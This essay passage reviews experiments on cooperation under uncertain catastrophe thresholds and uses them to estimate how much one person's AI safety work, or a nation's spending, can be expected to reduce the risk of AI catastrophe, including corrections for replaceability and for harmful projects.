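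### How narrow the range has to be

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, an extra chip within the range has an expected return of 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This falls below the €1 price when w exceeds about 15.8, so by the same reasoning, cooperation should break down when the range is wider than that. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this, again with ten groups of ten for each.

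| Threshold | Buyer's return on a €1 chip in the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the target | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Behaviour changed between the second and third rows, as predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so they aren't independent confirmation.

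Groups still contribute more when a threshold is unknown than when there is none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups with no threshold bought 49 chips on average. *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems* (Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter) reports from an experiment with 624 people that thresholds raise contributions, and that the threat of a loss raises them further.

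### Thresholds with unknown probabilities

Players who know that every threshold in a range is equally likely still know more than most people do about real thresholds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also withheld the probabilities from players. They used Milinski's game, in which six players start with €40 each and play ten rounds, but a group that fell short was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money.

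All ten groups with a known threshold of €120 reached it. Another ten groups knew that the threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and two of them paid at least €120. For the last ten, a participant in another room had distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values without knowing what the balls were for, and a draw from those balls set the threshold. Even the experimenters didn't know the probabilities, so the players' situation was close to the one imprecise credences are meant to describe. None of these groups reached €120.

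But €120 is a poor test of success when the threshold is unknown. If all the possible thresholds are equally likely, a group's expected earnings are highest when it pays €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The groups in that condition paid €101 on average, while purely selfish players would have paid €40 at most. They cooperated far better than the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, which bought 77 chips when 200 would have been best. One likely reason is that playing ten rounds let players see whether others were paying before they paid more.

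Groups that didn't know the probabilities paid €83 on average, with totals ranging from €26 to €118. With only ten groups in each condition, the €18 difference between conditions is about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies disagree about whether unknown probabilities make things worse.

*Sharing Information and Threshold Ambiguity in Public Bads Prevention* (Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani, 2025) found a less regular pattern in a Japanese experiment with 400 students, who played in groups of five that were reshuffled each round. The students had no endowment to spend. A player earned 60 points by refusing to cooperate, and everyone in the group received another 185 if enough of them cooperated. When players knew that three cooperators were enough, 42 percent of choices were cooperative. If those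 choices were independent, about 35 percent of groups would have succeeded. Cooperation fell to 32 percent when the number needed could be two, three or four, with unknown probabilities, but was 44 percent when it could be anything from one to five.

Free-riding doesn't explain that rise. If all five numbers were equally likely, a cooperator would have a one in five chance of deciding the outcome, whatever the others did. That chance is worth 37 points to him, less than the 60 he gives up, so a selfish player should never cooperate. The players may have assumed other probabilities or cared about more than their own points.

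### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as it gets closer. In a 2025 study by Hurlstone and colleagues, players in groups of six had $40 each and ten rounds to reach a threshold. Nine of the ten groups told that the threshold was $120 reached it. Of ten groups told only that it was between $0 and $240, three paid $120. Other groups started with that same range and received a surprise warning after five rounds. Four of ten paid $120 after learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and seven of ten did after learning that it was between $108 and $132.

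The narrow warning raised the average probability of avoiding the loss from 42 to 61 percent, although with so few groups a difference of that size could be due to chance. With the wider warning, the probability was 38 percent, even though groups paid slightly more. Those groups had learned that the first $84 would not reduce their risk. Only two groups with the narrow warning paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

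A larger experiment shows that groups can miss a threshold even when they know where it is. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online and ran 25 groups of five under each of six conditions, giving each player 40 tokens. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150. A fair share of 150 leaves a player with 10 tokens, while someone who contributes nothing in a group that fails keeps 4. At a threshold of 100, a fair share leaves 20, so players have much more to gain from trusting each other.

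When the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens, 28 percent of groups contributed 150. Other groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed more after the warning, but only 36 percent reached 150. A group could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had contributed 50 by then could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

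### A replication that found no effect

Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran a game very similar to Barrett and Dannenberg's but did not find the same sharp collapse. Groups of ten, with 20 tokens per player, faced either a known threshold of 150 or an uncertain one between 140 and 160 or between 100 and 200. Uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions or on the chance of reaching the threshold.

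Part of the explanation is that the expensive tokens cost €0.50 instead of €1. With a threshold range of 140 to 160, a token returned nearly €0.80 to its buyer, so even selfish players could keep cooperating. The lower price doesn't explain the result for the range of 100 to 200, where a token still returned only €0.20. Carlsson and colleagues point out that their players mostly kept their pledges. They also left out the five practice rounds in which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could see how others behaved. They don't claim that either difference conclusively explains the result. If the result did depend on practice rounds, it would be a weak guide to international negotiations.

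In another version of the game, every member had to reach the threshold separately. Groups did well when each player needed 15 tokens, but almost always failed when the threshold was uncertain. Selfishness alone doesn't explain these failures. If the threshold could be anything from 10 to 20 tokens and the other nine players each bought 20, the tenth player's 20th token would cost him €0.50 and reduce his expected losses by about €1.36. But if he suspects that any of the others will buy fewer, he can't make up the shortfall by buying more himself.

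### Other people's beliefs and the gap

Uncertainty about a threshold can lead people to contribute less, leaving a shortfall too large for one more person to cover. When players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment knew the threshold was 150 chips, nine players together bought about 136 on average, and the tenth could buy the remaining 14. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, nine players together bought about 69. The tenth could not cover the shortfall of at least 31 chips, because each player could buy at most 20.

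An estimate that ignored this reaction would be badly wrong. Someone who assumed that the other nine would still buy 135 chips would estimate that each further chip had a 1 percent chance of being pivotal, but given what the nine actually bought, the chance was usually zero.

The players in these experiments were deciding mainly about their own money, so their choices don't show what an impartial person should do. If the total is already between 100 and 200, a player who counts everyone's money equally should buy every chip he can, because each returns €2 to the group and costs at most €1. A wide range of possible thresholds gives him no reason to hold back. If the others buy only 69, an expensive chip can't prevent the loss and earns the group just €0.50, so he should buy only his ten cheap chips. Many selfish players make the same decision, but he makes it only because the others have bought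 so few.

A person's contribution might also influence what others contribute. Among Dannenberg's groups with unknown probabilities, those that paid more in the first round also tended to pay more later (a correlation of 0.78). This may be because some groups had more generous members. But 40 percent of the players in these groups said they had paid less than they planned because others paid little, compared with 3 percent when the threshold was known.

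### Announcing a danger line

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries would very likely cooperate if they knew a climate threshold with certainty. Climate Central reports that Barrett thinks uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero for that to happen, and that it never will.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, however, the widest range of uncertainty about the threshold that allows cooperation grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, selfish players could sustain cooperation across a range of 158 chips. A developer who believed that an AI catastrophe would kill him might likewise hold back without knowing exactly where the threshold lay, though he would have less reason to if he expected a rival to go ahead anyway.

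Announcing a more precise threshold than the evidence supports could increase cooperation for a while, but people tend to do just enough to meet a target. Seven of Dannenberg's ten groups with a known threshold paid exactly €120. If AI became dangerous below an announced capability limit, developers who trusted the limit would have a reason to build systems that were already dangerous.

Open disagreement about a threshold can also reduce cooperation. When Tawhidul and colleagues let players publish their guesses about the threshold, cooperation fell from 32 to 22 percent with the narrower range and from 44 to 34 percent with the wider one. They suggest giving people unified public information, which would be hard to do honestly when experts disagree. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts AI among these problems, adds that misinformation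 can create doubt about a threshold.

Governments can also agree on a limit without claiming that it marks the exact point of danger, and punish those who exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that don't take part. This gives a country a reason to join even if it doubts that its own emissions will push the total past a threshold. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman propose could work in the same way, but only if the penalty for breaking them outweighed the advantage. If a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe, the penalty would have to deter every company, because extra care by the others couldn't compensate for one that ignored the limit.

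## What one person's safety work can be expected to achieve

Hardly anyone expects a single researcher to prevent an AI catastrophe alone, though a single careless developer might cause one. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that a career in AI safety should be judged by the probability that the person averts a catastrophe, which can be tiny even when a catastrophe is likely. People who defend these careers often rely instead on the probability of the catastrophe itself, saying that the work must be worthwhile because the risk is so high.

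He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. When you hesitate, he points out that the chance of hell is 50 percent. The stranger is right, but that gives you no reason to pay, because paying him almost certainly won't affect the coin.

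Some readers answered that people usually cite a high risk as a reason for governments to act. The argument works for a government because it can probably do something about a large risk. A person choosing a career needs a further reason to think that she can too.

Thornley thinks you have a chance of influencing the outcome, because it is still open and a chain of at most about four steps, each from one person to someone they can influence, connects you to the presidents and company heads who will shape it. This makes your chances far better than the stranger's, but it doesn't show how large they are. If a message has a one in ten chance of getting through each of four steps, it reaches the president once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the president still has to act on it.

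### Pascal's mugging

The stranger's offer is a version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named. An unarmed mugger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough to make paying the better choice in expectation. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certain gain of 10²⁰, but few of us would treat the two alike. Critics say that people who work on AI safety have fallen for the same trick by chasing a tiny chance of vast value.

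Robert Wiblin, who writes about how to do the most good, replied to this charge in 2015 with an illustrative calculation. He supposed a 10 percent chance that people create superintelligence within a century, and a 30 percent chance that harder and earlier work could solve the safety problem. A team of five who spent their careers on it might add a hundredth of that 30 percent, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplied by the 10 percent chance of superintelligence, this gives the team a 0.03 percent chance of making the difference, or 0.006 percent (about 1 in 17,000) per person. This estimate does not depend on how much is at stake.

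Wiblin checked his guess against the size of the field, which five more people would have enlarged by a fifth at the time. AI safety organisations employed roughly 1,100 people in 2025, so five more would now add less than half a percent. If a team's effect depends on the proportional increase, each member's chance falls about fortyfold, to 1 in 670,000. But the calculation assumes a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within a century, which now looks much too low. Assuming near certainty instead raises each member's chance to about 1 in 67,000.

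He also wrote that safety work might prove unnecessary, fairly easy, a close call or almost impossible. An extra team matters mainly in a close call, as with the town below the dam, so his figure of 0.3 points depends on how likely a close call is.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that we needn't worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is 1 in a million or higher, because we routinely take such risks seriously. Its main example is that pilots rehearse for engine failure, although it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million.

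One problem with a fixed cut-off is that small risks add up, as they would for Parfit's reactor engineers. Another, as the same post points out, is that whether a risk counts as small depends on how we divide it. If a year of safety work has a 1 in 69,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, each working day has about a 1 in 15 million chance, so a rule against acting on anything below 1 in a million would allow the year's work as a whole but not any single day of it.

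One reader of the post proposed judging a probability by where it comes from rather than by its size. The chance of deciding an election may be 1 in 10 million, but it is based on thousands of past elections, while the mugger's probability has no evidence behind it and could be wrong by a factor of a billion. Estimates for safety work fall somewhere in between. Another reader mentioned multiplying five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about 170. That is a reason to examine the inputs, especially how much work the problem needs, which nobody has measured.

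### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to estimate the value of work on a problem when we don't know its difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes the problem is solved once the amount of work reaches a single threshold, D.

If D could plausibly be anything from x to y, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over its logarithm. The chance that z units are enough is then

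ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit adds about

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Economists would call the returns logarithmic, because every doubling of the total amount of safety work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Each further unit of work therefore adds less than the one before.

Suppose people will do 10,000 person-years of safety work by the deadline, and preventing a catastrophe takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years. The 10,000 is plausible because a field of 1,100 people would do that much work in about nine years. The table shows what one more person-year adds under three views of how much work is required. The bottom row uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50,000 person-years.

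| Probability of the requirement | Chance that one more person-year is pivotal | Chance that 10,000 are already enough |
|---|---|---|
| Even over logarithms | 0.000014 (1 in 69,000) | 33% |
| Even over amounts | 0.000001 (1 in a million) | 0.9% |
| Concentrated near 500,000 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

The lower limit based on Ord's argument about elections can't be used to choose between the top two rows. For the top row, the limit is only about 1 in 1.5 million.

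Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to prefer the top row. He says that someone who has no idea of a problem's order of magnitude shouldn't put more than about 30 percent probability on any tenfold range. The top row's even spread over logarithms nearly meets this condition, with a third in each tenfold range. The second row's even spread over amounts puts 90 percent between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which suits someone who is fairly sure the problem is very hard, so it isn't a neutral starting point. The condition doesn't determine a unique probability, because many other curves come as close to meeting it as the top row does.

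A little doubt about the bottom row makes a large difference, as it did with the T-shirt seller's records. Someone who is 90 percent confident that the requirement is near 500,000, and puts the other 10 percent on the top row, should estimate the chance of being pivotal at about 1 in 690,000.

Even in the top row, one more person-year adds less than the average one. The first 10,000 person-years together produce a 33 percent chance of success, or 0.000033 each, which is more than twice what the next one adds. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* originally overlooked this difference and divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. It now includes a correction, added after a reader pointed out that 500 people would probably achieve more than half of what 1,000 would.

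Learning that the problem is still unsolved raises the estimate slightly. If researchers have done 5,000 person-years of work and can tell that they haven't succeeded, success must require more than 5,000, and the chance that the 10,001st person-year is pivotal rises from 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 53,000. In AI safety, however, researchers may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded, because a method that works on today's models might fail on a superintelligence, and a method that is already sufficient might look unproven.

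### What we know about the problem

Logarithmic returns follow from assuming that we know almost nothing, but we often know more than that. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was obvious that $2 million couldn't pay for vaccinating billions of people. Under the logarithmic rule, though, going from $1 million to $2 million would have helped as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion.

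Cotton-Barratt describes a similar exception, in which a task of unknown difficulty includes a routine part of known size. If safety required 50,000 person-years of checking in addition to any new discovery, and only 10,000 would be done in time, one more person-year would have no chance of being pivotal. It could still help by attracting money and people for later work, as early work sometimes does.

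Returns are also logarithmic in a field that contains many separate problems, but the progress is real and visible, not just a higher probability of success. In Cotton-Barratt's account of research fields, roughly equal numbers of problems take about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of work, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Solving each group therefore takes about ten times as much work as solving the one before and does about the same good. He warns that this pattern fails if one problem matters far more than all the others. Someone who expects AI to cause many separate harms can therefore hope to see the results of her work, while someone who fears a single takeover may never find out whether her work mattered.

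### How much the whole task might cost

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what a whole country should pay. In his model the risk falls smoothly as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here N people each spend x, δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how well spending works. Jones starts with a 1 percent risk, half of which is removable. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent.

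In a draft from March 2025, Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He counts only people alive now and values each American life at $10 million. When he varies the inputs at random, the average is 8.1 percent, but spending nothing is best in a third of the simulations.

The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with his inputs. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending that share each year would cost each American about $134,000 over the ten years. The spending would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to include one year's cost where it should include ten. By a direct comparison of costs and benefits, even the first dollar is worth spending only if the initial risk is above about 2.5 percent.

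Many AI researchers put the existential risk above Jones's starting figure of 1 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the direct comparison supports spending about 10 percent of GDP a year. Jones's broader conclusion, which the published version keeps, is that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases. That may well be right for people who accept the researchers' estimates, but not at a risk of 1 percent.

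Jones's curve is also consistent with a single threshold at an unknown level of spending. For the removable part of the risk, it is as if each further year's GDP spent had an even chance of reaching that threshold. The curve is almost straight for small budgets, so later contributions reduce risk nearly as much as early ones. After 1 percent of a year's GDP has been spent, the next dollar reduces risk more than 99 percent as much as the first.

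But in Jones's model one person achieves very little. If a person-year of work costs $200,000, each one lowers the risk by about 1 in 40 billion at his starting values, compared with 1 in 69,000 in the top row of the table. Most of this difference comes from the assumed size of the task. A year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would pay for about 145 million person-years, while the table assumes that 1 million is certainly enough. Jones varies his figure widely and doesn't offer it as a measurement.

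Comparing safety work with giving the same $200,000 to charity shows whether such differences matter. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* puts the cost of saving a life through the best charities at about $5,000, so the donation would save 40 lives. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a person-year of safety work would need a 1 in 200 million chance of averting it to save as many lives in expectation. By the figures in the top row of the table, safety work is about 2,900 times better than the donation, and by those in the second row it is 200 times better. With Jones's starting values, it is about 200 times worse.

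*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much one career in AI safety lowers the risk of AI catastrophe. One estimate assumes logarithmic returns, a field of 350 people, and a 20-percentage-point fall in risk if the field grew to 100,000. Under those assumptions, one more career lowers the risk by 49 in a million. With 1,100 people in the field, the same formula gives 16 in a million. A linear estimate, which assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, gives 10 in a million.

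These results are close together because they all assume that the field can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. A third version assumes that 10% of the people achieve 90% of the reduction. The mean reduction per person is then 286 in a million, but the median person achieves only 31 in a million. Someone with evidence about her own abilities shouldn't simply use the mean.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* puts the value at the equivalent of a few million dollars in donations a year, using inputs its author considers very conservative. The author later endorsed the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. It is sensible to read all these estimates that way, since they can show what a view about the size of the task implies about careers but can't establish how large the task is.

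### What would have happened anyway

Pre-emption is a problem for careers as well as for emissions. Suppose a safety team hires a researcher, and the runner-up would have done 80 percent as much. The team gains a fifth of a person-year for each year she works. If there is an even chance that the runner-up finds other safety work, and he is just as productive there, the expected gain to the field is 0.6 person-years.

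The right correction therefore depends on whether the field is short of people or of places. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so the next applicant in line may be nearly as good. But many also accept fewer people than they have room for, and someone who fills an empty place doesn't displace another applicant.

Discoveries can be replaceable too. If other researchers would have found the same method two years later, finding it now matters only if the deadline arrives within those two years. If the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within two years is 19 percent. Because other researchers are less likely to make the same discovery soon in an unpopular line of research, such work may be worth more even if it is less likely to succeed.

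### Work that raises the risk

The table counts each person-year of work as either helping or doing nothing, and leaves out the chance that it does harm. Readers of Thornley's argument objected that anyone with a small chance of averting a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one. They pointed out that many people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field are making things worse, but disagree about which ones.

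Commenters on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* describe several ways safety work could do harm. Safety research might reassure decision-makers who ought to be worried. Researchers might publish dangerous ideas because their careers depend on publishing. Fixing small failures might prevent the alarm that would have led to better precautions. One commenter quotes Alexander Berger on Michael Nielsen's suggestion that early warnings about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI development.

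Some of these effects are easy to include. Suppose 80 percent of projects move the field forward by one person-year for each year of work, and the other 20 percent set it back by the same amount. The expected effect is then 60 percent of the original figure. But if each harmful project sets the field back by four person-years, the expected effect is zero, however high the stakes are. One reader's test for a Pascal's mugging is whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. By that test, the argument for safety work would be a Pascal's mugging if nobody knew whether the work helped or harmed on balance, however likely a catastrophe was.

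*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends judging safety research by whether it improves safety relative to general capabilities. More capable models often do better on safety measures, so a better score alone doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. This standard is useful for judging a research project but harder to apply to a new law or a public warning.

In *AI Safety* (2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work could be harmful even when it does exactly what it is meant to do. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

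1. AI will fail badly at some point, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

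An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control is much harder than damage. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, falling behind briefly would be enough for disaster.

A better objection is that the first failure may not be the last. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They answer that AI is less predictable than the terrorist's plan. A small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, while a good safety record might attract investment and bring the larger one sooner.

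Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people, but the accident would have alarmed governments into lowering the risk of extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, preventing the accident increases expected deaths if the alarm would have lowered that risk by more than 1 in 800,000, unless the measure also lowers it. Preventing the accident could therefore do more harm than good even if extinction is far from certain. It could just as easily do more good than harm, because the accident might instead weaken governments or start an arms race, and a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 could outweigh the lost warning.

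The argument also doesn't apply equally to every kind of safety work. A reader of *AI Safety* objects that Yudkowsky and others mainly call for a halt, which is nothing like the climber's chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. They also allow that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. Their argument is strongest against work that mainly makes today's systems reliable enough to sell, and so funds more powerful ones. It is much weaker against work that helps people decide when to stop or limits the damage if they don't.

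### Contributions that work only together

The table also treats all person-years as interchangeable. Hindriks (2021), in *The problem of insignificant hands*, describes three nurses who each have a different medicine. Their patient will survive only if she gets all three. One medicine alone does nothing, but once two nurses have given theirs, the third decides whether the patient lives.

Suppose a safety plan has five parts, such as a way to test models, a law that requires the tests and an agency to enforce it. The plan works only if all five parts are in place. If each has an independent 50 percent chance, the plan has a 3.1 percent chance of working. Someone who guarantees one part raises this to 6.3 percent. If the other four parts each had a 95 percent chance, the same work would raise the plan's chance from 41 to 81 percent.

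Any one of the Swiss cheese layers is enough, so improving a layer does more good when the others are likely to fail, whereas improving one of these five parts does more good when the others are likely to succeed. A person therefore needs to know how her work combines with other people's, which a count of person-years doesn't show.

She may also do more by helping with someone else's part. If all five parts start at 50 percent and she finds people who raise two of them to 90 percent, the plan's chance of success rises to about 10 percent. That is more than twice the improvement she would get from finishing one part herself.

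### When the prospect is good enough

Hindriks thinks that morality requires a contribution only if its prospect of success is good enough. He sets three conditions:

- The contribution raises the probability of the outcome by enough.
- The outcome is likely enough overall.
- The person has adequate reason to believe both.

How much is enough depends on what is at stake and what the contributor has to give up. People searching a shopping centre for a child's lost teddy bear may stop after an hour, but they must keep searching for a lost child, even if the chance of success is the same.

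Hindriks applies this to three hikers who meet a fourth, dying of thirst. She will live only if all three give her their water, and one flatly refuses. Hindriks concludes that the other two needn't give theirs, because it would be futile. The one who refuses still has a duty to give his, since the others would join him. If he might change his mind, the other two should try to persuade him, which Hindriks calls a duty to mobilise.

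Hindriks presents his view as an alternative to Kagan's, which he says would require people to contribute even when success is impossible. This objection is unfair to Kagan because a contribution with no chance of helping has no expected benefit, as Hindriks later accepts. Expected value also explains why the two hikers should try persuasion first.

The views differ over the second condition. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent saves as many lives in expectation as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Hindriks could require people to work on raising it from 50 percent but excuse them from raising it from 1 percent, because success would remain unlikely. I find this hard to accept when both require the same sacrifice. He can reply that the stakes are so high that even a 1 percent chance is enough, but he gives no way to calculate where the limits are. His account therefore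 can't determine whether someone must take up work with a 1 in 69,000 chance of being pivotal.

It is more helpful to compare safety work with the best alternative use of the same effort. Suppose a catastrophe has only a 10 percent chance of happening without enough safety work, and the corrections for replaceability and for harmful projects each cut the effect by 40 percent. A person-year in the top row of the table then has a 1 in 1.9 million chance of averting a catastrophe, still about 100 times the 1 in 200 million chance that would make it as good as the charity. A person-year in the second row is about seven times as good as the charity. The verdicts below use this comparison.

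| Shape of the harm | State of the evidence | Verdict on one more person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate losses | Similar work has reduced them | Worth doing if the next year's results, not the average ones, justify the cost |
| One threshold | Nobody knows the order of magnitude, and both success and failure are realistic | Worth doing, even after large corrections |
| One threshold | Good evidence puts it far from any total people will reach | Not worth doing for its direct effect; look for ways to gain time or bring in more people |
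| One threshold | Several probabilities are defensible | Required if even the lowest justifies the cost; if only some do, the common decision rules disagree |
| One threshold that several parts must reach together | The other parts are likely to be ready | Worth doing, and especially valuable on a missing part |
| One threshold that several parts must reach together | The other parts are unlikely to be ready | Help with the other parts first |
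| Any shape | The work could as easily raise the risk as lower it | Not worth doing, whatever the stakes, until there is evidence about its direction |
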